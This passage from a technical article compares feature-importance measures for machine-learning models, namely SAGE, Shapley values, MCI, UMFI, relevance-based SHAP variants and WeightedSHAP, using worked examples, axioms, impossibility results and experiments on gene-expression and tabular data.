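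The restricted model $f_S$ is the conditional value function from before, and $v_f$ measures how much better $f_S$ predicts than the model's average output does. SAGE values are the Shapley values of $v_f$.

With cross-entropy loss, $v(S)$ is the mutual information between $Y$ and $X_S$, which is how many bits of uncertainty about $Y$ are removed by knowing the inputs in $S$. With squared error, it is the part of the variance of $Y$ that those inputs explain. Universal predictive power never falls when an input is added to $S$, because the best predictor can ignore the new input. *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2022) proves this for mutual information.

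For both of these losses, the two measures coincide if $f$ is the best possible predictor, since averaging its output over the absent inputs gives the best predictor for each coalition. The SAGE values of such a predictor therefore describe the data rather than the model's mechanism. Conditional scores for single predictions have the same limitation. The SAGE software avoids it by using interventional sampling, which was chosen because it is easier but, as Covert and colleagues note, also moves the scores closer to the model's mechanism.

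One of their tests shows why it is useful to measure importance for a fixed model. They took a model that predicts the success of a bank's marketing calls and added one to every month in the test data. The SAGE value of the month fell well below its earlier level, which pointed to the error. Universal predictive power could not have revealed it, because a model trained on the shifted months would predict just as well as one trained on the originals.

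Explaining a single model is a much less reliable way to learn about the data. At each split, a boosted tree has to choose one of several correlated inputs, and *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes this choice as effectively arbitrary. Changing the random seed can reorder the SHAP ranking while accuracy stays about the same. A single ensemble with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible scores of all the methods compared, so using a bigger model doesn't help.

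### The duplication problem

Retraining on every coalition removes the dependence on one model's arbitrary choices, but the Shapley value still has trouble with correlated inputs. Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, show this with three independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome

$$y = f_1 \text{ AND } (f_2 \text{ OR } f_3).$$

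The value function is mutual information. All three inputs together determine $y$, so $v(N)$ is the entropy of $y$, about 0.95 bits. $f_1$ adds 0.55 bits on its own, 0.66 if one other input is present, and 0.75 if both are. $f_2$ and $f_3$ each add 0.05, 0.16 and 0.25 bits in the same cases. The Shapley values of $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are 0.65, 0.15 and 0.15.

Duplicating $f_1$ three times gives the data four identical columns. Each copy gets a Shapley value of 0.15, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and become the most important inputs. Only the first copy to join adds anything, so the four copies split that contribution. Their total also falls from 0.65 bits to 0.59, because $f_2$ and $f_3$ now usually join after some copy of $f_1$, which is when they add most. With only two extra copies, each copy of $f_1$ would still rank first, at 0.20 compared with 0.18 for $f_2$ and $f_3$.

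This result is awkward for a biologist who suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease and therefore measures many of its proteins, because doing so lowers the score of each one. The inputs don't have to be exact copies for this to happen. The published version of the work, *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Fu and colleagues, 2021), gives an example in which the outcome equals $X_1$ and further inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with it. As the number of these inputs grows, all the Shapley values approach 0, including that of $X_1$, even though $X_1$ predicts the outcome perfectly. By the Shapley formula, a hundred such inputs reduce the value of $X_1$ from 1 to about 0.11.

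Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI) replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\text{MCI}_i = \max_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

In the example, the largest marginal contribution is 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.25 each for $f_2$ and $f_3$. Extra copies of $f_1$ create many new coalitions, but each has the same value as a coalition with at most one copy, so no input's largest marginal contribution increases.

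| Score (bits) | $f_1$ | $f_2$, $f_3$ | Each of four copies of $f_1$ | $f_2$, $f_3$ with the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| MCI | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

(The names vary. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the solo value "marginal importance" and the leave-one-out value "conditional importance".)

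MCI and leave-one-out agree before the duplication because these inputs complement one another, so each adds most when all the others are present. Copies don't affect solo values either, but solo values miss an input that matters only in combination with others. For example, if $y$ is the exclusive OR of two inputs (1 when exactly one of them is 1), each input has a solo value of 0 and an MCI of 1 bit.

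### Axioms and uniqueness

Catav and colleagues argue that Shapley's axioms are better suited to dividing a cost among beneficiaries than to studying a phenomenon. They propose three other axioms for value functions that are 0 for the empty set and never decrease when an input is added.

The marginal contribution axiom requires an input's score to be at least its leave-one-out value. The elimination axiom requires that deleting other inputs from the list never raises an input's score. The minimalism axiom selects the smallest score that satisfies both. Without minimalism the score would not be unique, since doubling every MCI score also satisfies the other two axioms.

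MCI is the only score that satisfies all three axioms. Let $S^*$ be the coalition to which input $i$ adds most. If every input outside $S^* \cup \{i\}$ is deleted, the leave-one-out value of $i$ is $v(S^* \cup \{i\}) - v(S^*)$, which is its MCI. By the marginal contribution axiom, the score of $i$ on the reduced list is at least this large. By the elimination axiom, its score on the full list is no smaller. Any score that obeys these two axioms is therefore at least as large as MCI. MCI also obeys both, because the leave-one-out value is one of the contributions in the maximum, and deleting inputs only leaves fewer coalitions to choose from. MCI is therefore the smallest score that obeys the first two axioms, as minimalism requires.

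The elimination axiom is the most substantive one. The Shapley value violates it, since deleting the three copies raises the value of $f_1$ from 0.15 to 0.65. Catav and colleagues defend the axiom by arguing that adding inputs can reveal an input's importance, as in the exclusive OR, but cannot take away predictive power it has already shown. Someone who thinks redundancy makes an input less important would reject the second claim, so the theorem is unlikely to change their mind.

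The axiom also allows a positive score for a feature that is unrelated to the outcome on its own. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) gives an example in which smoking causes both cancer and gum chewing, doctors recommend gum for earache, and nobody recorded who smokes. Earache alone doesn't help predict cancer. Among people who chew gum, however, those without an earache are more likely to be smokers, so earache adds predictive power once gum is in the coalition. MCI uses each feature's largest contribution, so earache gets a positive score. The score correctly reflects earache's predictive value, but a naive researcher might conclude that earaches have something to do with cancer.

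### The properties that replace efficiency and additivity

MCI satisfies symmetry and gives null players a score of 0. An input's MCI is never smaller than its solo, leave-one-out or Shapley value, because the first two are among the contributions over which MCI takes the maximum, and the Shapley value is an average of those contributions.

MCI satisfies super-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that the scores of the inputs in any coalition sum to at least the value of that coalition. If the members join one at a time, their contributions add up to $v(S)$, and no contribution is larger than the MCI of the input that joins. In the AND-OR example the scores sum to 1.25 bits, although there are only 0.95 bits to explain in the outcome, and with the three extra copies they sum to 3.5 bits. MCI scores are therefore not shares of a total. Each score corresponds to a coalition in which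 the input adds most, and Catav and colleagues suggest that a scientist may learn something from this context.

The MCI axioms replace additivity with sub-additivity, which means that the score for a sum of two value functions is at most the sum of the separate scores. Suppose that in half of all cases either of two inputs, $A$ or $B$, is enough to gain one unit of predictive power, and that in the other half it takes both. $A$ has an MCI of 1 in each half, for an average of 1. In the averaged value function, though, $A$ adds 0.5 whether or not $B$ is present, so its global MCI is only 0.5. Harel and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy the MCI axioms and also have global scores that are averages of local ones. An analyst therefore can't use MCI to trace a global score back to individual patients. SAGE values allow this because the Shapley value is linear.

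### The breast-cancer experiment

Catav and colleagues tested the scores on gene-expression data from 571 patients, each with one of four subtypes of breast cancer. They used 50 of the 17,814 genes, which Covert and colleagues had chosen by taking a few genes with known links to the disease and adding others at random. The value of a coalition was the cross-validated performance of a logistic regression trained on those genes alone. They computed both the Shapley value and MCI from the same $2^{15}$ random orders of adding genes, averaging each gene's marginal contributions for the Shapley value and taking the largest for MCI.

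They measured ranking quality with a standard index that gives most weight to the top positions and equals 1 when the known cancer genes come first. To measure stability, they added three copies of each method's top-ranked gene, then computed a distance between the old and new rankings, where 0 means no change.

| Score | Quality, top 3 | Quality, top 10 | Quality, all 50 | Change, top 3 | Change, top 10 | Change, all 50 |
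|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCI | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Shapley | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Solo | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

MCI did better than the Shapley value, and leave-one-out did badly because correlated genes can replace one another. But solo values, which need only one model per gene, did as well as MCI almost everywhere, scoring slightly lower in the top 20 (0.82 against 0.88). Catav and colleagues take this to mean that the genes have no significant synergies. Covert and colleagues had similarly found, when they retrained models on random sets of these genes, that the sum of the solo values tracked performance about as well as the sum of the SAGE values (correlations of 0.87 and 0.86).

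The choice of model may also have contributed, because a logistic regression adds up the separate effects of its inputs and so cannot learn an exclusive OR, even if two genes have that relation. The experiment supports MCI over the Shapley value for correlated inputs, but it gives little reason to prefer MCI to solo values, because it was unlikely to reveal the kind of interaction that MCI is designed to capture.

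Experiments on six further datasets tested only stability. The MCI scores were nearly identical with and without the copies, whereas the Shapley value of the copied input always fell. On the heart-disease and wine-quality data, it fell far enough that the input no longer ranked first. On the other four datasets, the input stayed first, sometimes by a much smaller margin. MCI was not always more stable further down the ranking. Over all eleven wine inputs, its ranking changed by 0.18, compared with 0.05 for the Shapley value.

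### Should an engineer want duplication invariance?

Catav and colleagues recommend MCI for explaining data, and say that Shapley-based methods work well for explaining models. Their example is a model that predicts workers' salaries from age, education, experience, gender and last salary. The model may rely almost entirely on last salary, which already reflects the other features. An engineer checking the model needs to see this reliance, while a scientist studying pay wants to know that education matters too.

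Harel and colleagues describe a case with two identical columns. A lasso puts all its weight on one of them, while ridge regression, which penalises large weights more heavily, splits the weight equally. The two models make the same predictions. But if the data feed for one column breaks, the lasso fails completely if it relies on that column and is unaffected otherwise, while the ridge model is partly wrong in either case. MCI with retrained models gives the two columns equal scores, so the scores do not show how a broken feed would affect either model.

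One could apply the maximum to a fixed model with interventional sampling, but duplication invariance would then fail. Suppose the outcome equals the value shared by the two columns, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. The column the lasso uses has an MCI of 1, and the other has an MCI of 0. The ridge model averages the columns, so one column alone gives half the correct output and removes 0.75 of the loss, and adding the other removes the remaining 0.25. Both columns therefore have an MCI of 0.75, whereas invariance would require 1. The scores should differ between the two models, so duplication invariance would be a defect here.

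The uniqueness theorem doesn't carry over to a fixed model either, because adding an input can lower the model's predictive power. For example, the model $2x_1 - x_2$ also predicts perfectly when the two columns are identical, but given only $x_2$ it outputs $-x_2$, which is a worse prediction than it makes with no inputs.

Harel and colleagues generalise the conflict. If a score has the SHAP properties and must be the same for the data and for any model that predicts the data perfectly, every coalition must have a value of 0 in the data. The proof uses a model that has learned from only one of two duplicate columns, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. A better formula therefore could not settle the disagreement between scientist and engineer.

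### A maximum over noisy estimates

Taking the maximum over a sample of coalitions can only miss the best one, so Catav and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on MCI. That is true when the values $v(S)$ are exact. In practice they come from models trained on limited data, and the maximum then tends to select whichever coalition has the luckiest error. An irrelevant input, whose true contribution is always 0, would on average score about 3.2 standard errors above 0 if one took the largest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed estimates. Averaging the same estimates would give a score close to 0. (Real estimates share the same data, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller.)

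The bias disappears with enough data, but the guarantee is demanding. Catav and colleagues prove that all $n$ scores are within $\varepsilon$ of their true values, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log_2 \frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta} + n\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the largest number of candidate models for any coalition. For 50 genes and an error of 0.1 on a loss between 0 and 1, this comes to more than 10,000 patients. It is a worst-case bound, and far fewer may be enough, but the study had 571.

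Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, tested MCI for false positives. They took the same 50 genes and shuffled the values of the 40 without a known link to breast cancer, so that any remaining association was due to chance. To save time, they considered only coalitions of at most two other genes, which still leaves 1,226 per gene. Over 200 runs with random forests, all 40 shuffled genes had a median MCI above 0. The ten genes with a known link scored higher, so the ranking was still useful, but a positive MCI score is not evidence that an input matters. One could compare each score with the scores of shuffled columns, which have the same bias.

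### Later alternatives

Janssen and colleagues also propose a replacement, ultra-marginal feature importance (UMFI). To score input $i$, one first transforms the other inputs so that they carry no information about $i$, while keeping everything else they reveal about the outcome. If $Z_i$ stands for the transformed inputs, the score is

$$\text{UMFI}_i = v(Z_i \cup \{i\}) - v(Z_i).$$

This is a leave-one-out value computed after removing the redundancy. In the AND-OR example, scoring $f_1$ involves removing its copies, and the resulting scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as for MCI.

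The two scores differ when inputs are both correlated and interacting. MCI can only capture the joint effect of two such inputs in a coalition that contains the partner, but the information the two inputs share then reduces the measured contribution. In a simulation with two correlated pairs, only one of which had an interaction, MCI scored all four inputs about equally, while UMFI scored the interacting pair higher. UMFI also handles the earache problem better. Removing the effect of earaches from gum chewing leaves a cleaner sign of smoking, to which earache adds no information. In a simulation of this problem, MCI assigned more than half of the total importance to two inputs with no causal connection to the outcome, while UMFI assigned them almost none.

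The number of models UMFI must train is proportional to the number of inputs. Within an hour, Janssen and colleagues could score 19 inputs with exact MCI and about 3,000 to 4,000 with UMFI. (MCI needs much less computation when inputs have diminishing returns, which a later section discusses.) UMFI gave 39 of the 40 shuffled genes a median score of 0 when it used linear regression to remove dependence, and 31 when it used optimal transport, a method that reshapes distributions. But UMFI's scores varied several times as much between runs as MCI's, and neither linear regression nor optimal transport removed the dependence in a hydrology dataset whose inputs shared more information.

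Other researchers want redundancy to lower the score. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, propose a "minimal axiom", under which an input scores 0 exactly when it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. They aim to avoid false discoveries, and the axiom lets them use existing tests for conditional independence. *MCIR* (2026) follows the same principle with a score that compares each input with a small group of related inputs and equals 0 when the input is fully redundant.

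The difference shows up in a simple case from Reyero Lobo and colleagues, where the outcome depends only on $X_0$, and $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.6 with it. If the outcome equals $X_0$ and both inputs are normally distributed, the scores as fractions of the variance are:

| Score | $X_0$ | $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 1 | 0.36 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.64 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| MCI | 1 | 0.36 |
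| UMFI | 1 | 0.36 |
| Decorrelated leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |

The last row divides the leave-one-out value by the share of the input's variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For a linear model, this gives the squared coefficient, so correlation no longer lowers the score of $X_0$.

Under the minimal axiom, the Shapley value of $X_1$ is a false positive and its MCI is a worse one. But if measuring $X_0$ requires a biopsy and $X_1$ only a blood test, a doctor needs the value 0.36. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that no single index suits every purpose. Exact copies are also a problem for their axiom, since two identical columns that each predict the outcome perfectly would both score 0. They therefore assume that no input is a function of the others, and suggest filtering out repeated inputs or choosing one representative of each group beforehand.

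## Whether high scores identify the inputs a model relies on

People usually read a high score as evidence that a model relies on an input, and a score near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Checking this requires a definition of reliance that doesn't depend on the scores. Three common definitions each give a test for a fixed model. An input passes the relevance test if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values determine the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. It passes the change test if changing it alone changes the output, and the performance test if the model predicts worse without it.

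These tests can disagree. Suppose a model reports disease if a scan shows either a shadow on the lung or the watermark of a particular clinic. On a scan with both, the watermark passes the relevance test, because its presence alone guarantees the output. It fails the change test, because erasing it leaves the shadow, so the model still reports disease. The result of the performance test depends on the data. If the clinic treats mostly sick patients, the model does worse there without the watermark, but it may do better elsewhere. The Shapley values are those of "1 OR 1". If the watermark and the shadow are each present half the time, each scores 1/8, so here the watermark's score reveals a reliance that the change test does not detect.

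In other cases the score fails. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) studies a classifier that uses $x_1$ as a switch, returning $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. In this and the other small models below, the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, so conditional and interventional scores agree.

| Example | Input | Relevant? | Does changing it alone change the output? | Shapley value |
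|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), output 1 | $x_1$ | yes | no | 0 |
| | $x_2$ | yes | yes | 3/8 |
| | $x_3$ | yes | no | 1/8 |
| (1,0,1), output 0 | $x_1$ | yes | yes | −1/4 |
| | $x_2$ | yes | yes | −3/8 |
| | $x_3$ | no | no | 1/8 |

At (1,1,1), $x_1$ adds 1/4 when only $x_2$ is present, because the model is then certain to return $x_2$. It subtracts 1/4 when only $x_3$ is present, because the model then does not use $x_3$. These contributions cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 even though it determines which of the other two inputs the model returns. At (1,0,1), the model returns $x_2$ and does not use $x_3$, but $x_3$ still scores 1/8.

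Researchers also misread scores of zero in practice. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### An irrelevant input with the largest score

The definition of relevance comes from logic. Call a set $S$ of inputs sufficient for the prediction $f(x)$ if

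$$f(z) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if you remove any input from it. Equivalently, an input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that can alter the prediction when they change together. An irrelevant input is therefore never needed to keep the prediction or to change it.

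*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives a classifier in which an irrelevant input gets the largest score. The classifier has four binary inputs and returns 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly two of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ equal 1. For the input (1,1,1,1), it returns 0 because $x_1, x_2, x_3$ all equal 1. Fixing these three values guarantees the output, and no set that omits one of them does, so $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ is the only minimal sufficient set, and $x_4$ is irrelevant because it is not in it. Changing any one of the other three inputs to 0 flips the output to 1, while changing only $x_4$ has no effect.

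The expected output depends only on whether $x_4$ is present and on how many of the other three inputs are:

| How many of $x_1, x_2, x_3$ are present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output without $x_4$ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Expected output with $x_4$ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Contribution of $x_4$ | 3/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, so the score of $x_4$ is the average of the last row, 11/64, or about 0.17. The four scores must sum to the output minus the average output, $0 - 3/16$, so the other three scores sum to −23/64, or about −0.12 each.

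These numbers are correct as averages. As long as at least one of the other three inputs is unknown, learning that $x_4 = 1$ doubles the expected output. The score reflects this increase, even though the actual output was 0. But someone who wants to know why the output was 0, or how to change it, will look first at $x_4$, which doesn't explain that output and can't be used to change it.

The same construction works for four or more inputs. The input $x_n$ acts as a gate, and the rest of the classifier returns 1 if exactly one of the other inputs is 0. The distortion grows with the number of inputs. With eleven inputs, the irrelevant gate scores about 0.090 and each of the others scores about −0.0095.

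It is less clear how often this happens. Of the roughly 4.3 billion Boolean functions of five inputs, Huang and Marques-Silva's formula guarantees only 15 in which an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one. They describe their bounds as loose, and after searching small functions they call such problems "not at all uncommon". But neither result is about trained models.

The problem also occurs with non-Boolean outputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use a regression tree that returns 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it returns −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$. At (1,1), $x_1$ alone fixes the output but scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 1/4, the entire difference between the output and the average. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows the same problem in a continuous model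 with a limit on how steeply its output can change, so the sudden jumps of a decision tree aren't the cause.

### Changing the value function

Huang and Marques-Silva first presented these cases as a refutation of Shapley values for explaining models. The later papers from the same group defend the Shapley formula and blame the value function. Létoffé and colleagues replace the expected output with

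$$v_{\text{suf}}(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the four-input classifier, only $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$ and the full coalition have value 1. This is a unanimity game, so the first three inputs score 1/3 each and $x_4$ scores 0. For the switch at (1,1,1), the scores are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so $x_1$ no longer scores 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under $v_{\text{suf}}$ an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) links the new scores to the Shapley–Shubik index of voting power, which rates voters by how often they are critical to a decision.

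A milder change is to let $v(S)$ be the probability that the prediction stays the same when only $S$ is fixed. Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees with more than two classes. An irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 43 of 112 examples with ordinary SHAP and in none with the new value function. However, the trees came from the group's own collection of problem cases. The change also can't help a classifier whose only outputs are 0 and 1, because the new value function is then either the old one or 1 minus it, so the scores can change only in sign. In the four-input example, $x_4$ would score −0.17 and still rank first.

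Computing the fully corrected scores, which use $v_{\text{suf}}$, is NP-hard even for some kinds of logical circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. Any other score that is 0 exactly for irrelevant inputs would also be hard to compute, because computing it also decides which inputs are relevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that this decision is already NP-hard for very simple classifiers.

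The group's software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it checks whether a coalition fixes the prediction across only a finite sample of examples, so the result depends on the sample. If the sample is the training data, an input whose exact value occurs in only one row counts as sufficient by itself, because no other row has the same value and a different prediction.

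Létoffé and colleagues compared the two rankings on 50 test examples from each of ten tabular datasets and on 20 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They measured overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, concentrating on the top five inputs. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris data, which have only four inputs, but below 0.55 on nine of the eleven datasets, including MNIST, where it was 0.00. The choice of value function therefore matters for trained models as well as specially built ones. The researchers used nuSHAP as the standard, so the comparison doesn't show which ranking is better. SHAP's estimation error may account for part of the gap.

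Whether the correction is worth making depends on whether the user wants to know which inputs are relevant. Merrick and Taly, in *The Explanation Game* (2019), call an input irrelevant if changing it never changes the output, for any example. Such an input always has baseline and interventional scores of 0. By this definition $x_4$ is relevant, because the model returns 0 whenever $x_4 = 0$. A company deciding which data it can stop collecting needs Merrick and Taly's definition, while a rejected applicant is better served by Huang and Marques-Silva's, which concerns a single decision.

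Relevance shares a weakness that critics have found in interventional scores, since its guarantee must hold for every combination of input values, including combinations that never occur. The earlier model $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$ always returns $x_1$ on data where the two inputs are copies. But fixing $x_1$ does not fix its output for arbitrary $x_2$, so $x_2$ counts as relevant. The weakness is more extreme for relevance because a single exception breaks the guarantee, whereas an average gives rare combinations little weight.

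NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* in 2023, but *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023), which makes the same case with a decision tree. The counterexamples do show that exact Shapley values of the expected output don't reliably identify which inputs fix a prediction or could change it.

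### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the change test. They ask what a user can infer from the scores about the model's behaviour when one input $j$ moves within $\delta$ of its present value. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher credit score would raise this applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the output responds to the watermark at all.

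Their theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, which is the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. This is narrower than the linearity axiom for value functions. SHAP with the interventional value function has both properties. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the example, also has both. Conditional scores are linear in this sense only if the inputs are independent, because otherwise an input that the model ignores can get a nonzero score.

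At least some of the reference data must also lie outside the interval from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose the user must decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, by looking only at the scores. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that rise, and the sensitivity the lowest over all models that fall. The theorem states that

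$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A coin flip achieves exactly 1, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee anything better.

A model that responds to a single input is enough to show why. Let the example be $x = 0$ and the interval run from −1 to 1, and suppose half the reference data lie at 0 and half at 3. If $f(0) = 0$, completeness forces the score to be

$$f(0) - \frac{f(0) + f(3)}{2} = -\frac{f(3)}{2}.$$

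The score therefore depends only on the output at 3, which the model's behaviour inside the interval does not constrain. One model can rise with slope 1 inside the interval, another can fall with slope −1, and a third can stay flat. All three score 5 if each then runs in a straight line to −10 at 3, and 0 if each runs to 0 instead. The general proof uses the same method to construct pairs of models that have the same score but differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about.

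Bilodeau and colleagues blame both completeness and the use of distant reference examples. Giving up completeness would not help in this example, because when a model responds to only one input, that input makes the same interventional contribution to every coalition. Its solo, leave-one-out and Banzhaf values therefore all equal its Shapley value, and none of them can be used to distinguish the rising model from the falling one.

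The theorem is about the worst case, so the scores could still be informative for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for a much simpler class, the functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At $x = 1$, with reference data for which the mean of $X^n$ is between 1/2 and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs with probability between 1/4 and 1/2.

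The theorem does not apply to linear models. Their score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so anyone who knows the input's value and its mean can recover the slope, unless the two are equal. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient when the question is about a small enough neighbourhood, since the gradient is the local slope, but the gradient fails for larger neighbourhoods. SHAP still fails when there is a limit on how steep the model can be.

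Asking the model directly works too. Suppose the output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random evaluations, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm and detects the change with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

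For $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations give a probability of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, reaching an estimated total of roughly 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark. For one input, however, the change test takes less computation than estimating a Shapley value, and it shows whether the model relies on that input.

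### Experiments with a known answer

To see whether trained networks behave better than the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, with different random seeds, and scored 20 test examples per network. They found the true answer by changing one input by up to 10% of its range in either direction, in 20 steps, and recording the network's outputs.

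The recourse task was to decide whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it, and a score above a threshold counted as "yes". The spurious-feature task was to decide whether the output varied unusually strongly with the input, and there the threshold applied to the score's absolute value. Each task was run with 40 thresholds.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the example, did much better on some tabular tasks. On images, none of the methods clearly beat guessing.

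Part of the recourse result comes from how the scores are interpreted in the test. In a linear model, an input with a positive weight has a negative score when it is below its mean, although raising it would raise the output. If the data are symmetric around the mean, the sign of the score therefore matches the slope only half the time, even for a model too simple for the theorem to apply. The warning is still fair, because Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that uses scores in this way, but the mismatch comes from misreading the score rather than from a lack of information in it. The spurious-feature task avoids the problem with signs, but a linear model's score is still small for any input near its mean, however large the weight.

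The image results are weaker evidence because estimation may have caused some of the failures. To save time, the SHAP software hid groups of pixels, while the true answers were for single pixels. Estimation error is a less likely explanation for the table results, since each table had roughly ten inputs and the estimates used 500 sampled coalitions.

Tests with a planted fault can give a more favourable result. For example, SAGE values revealed the shifted month column in the bank-marketing data. That test concerned an input's contribution to accuracy, so it did not require inferring the model's slope at a particular example.

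### Adding inputs in order of score

Another way to test a ranking is to delete inputs in order of importance and see how fast the prediction changes, or to start with none and add them. Kwon and Zou use the second version to argue that the Shapley value's equal weighting of coalition sizes can produce a poor ranking. For each example, they add inputs from the largest absolute score to the smallest and sum the remaining errors:

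$$\text{AUP} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left| f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_{T_k} = x_{T_k}\right] \right|,$$

where $T_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked inputs. The name stands for "area under the prediction recovery error curve", and lower is better.

They first study linear models with correlated, normally distributed inputs, where every contribution has an exact formula. Take $f(x) = 1.5x_1 + x_2$, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, and explain the output of −0.5 at (1, −2):

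| Input | Solo value | Leave-one-out value | Shapley value | Error if only this input is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| $x_2$ | −3.8 | −2.6 | −3.2 | 3.3 |

The Shapley value ranks $x_2$ first, but $x_1$ alone gives a better estimate of the output. The leave-one-out values rank $x_1$ first, and with two inputs they always give the best order by this measure, because the error left when only one input is known equals the other's leave-one-out value. So in this case the measure favours scores that give more weight to large coalitions. The Shapley value gives the wrong order here because the two inputs push the output in opposite directions, and the solo values, which get half the weight, exaggerate the effect of $x_2$.

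With more inputs there is also a problem of noise. In a simulation with 100 inputs and the same correlation, leave-one-out values followed the prediction better than Shapley values did, but were harder to estimate. Kwon and Zou's method, WeightedSHAP, replaces the equal weights on coalition sizes with whichever weights do best on a measure that the user chooses:

| Score | AUP | Estimation error |
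|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The improvement in AUP is partly automatic. WeightedSHAP uses whichever weights minimise AUP, and the options included equal weights, which give the Shapley value, so its AUP could not be worse than the Shapley value's. The same applies to the prediction-recovery results on real data. For these, Kwon and Zou trained gradient-boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets and chose among 13 sets of weights.

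Their tests against the true outcomes are more informative, because the weights were not directly optimised for these. On a dataset about noise from aerofoils, WeightedSHAP's ordering reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten inputs, and the Shapley ordering never got that low with any number of inputs. On a fraud dataset, WeightedSHAP's ordering reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 inputs, and the Shapley ordering always stayed below that. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one. WeightedSHAP also beat MCI in these comparisons, although MCI is meant for explaining data.

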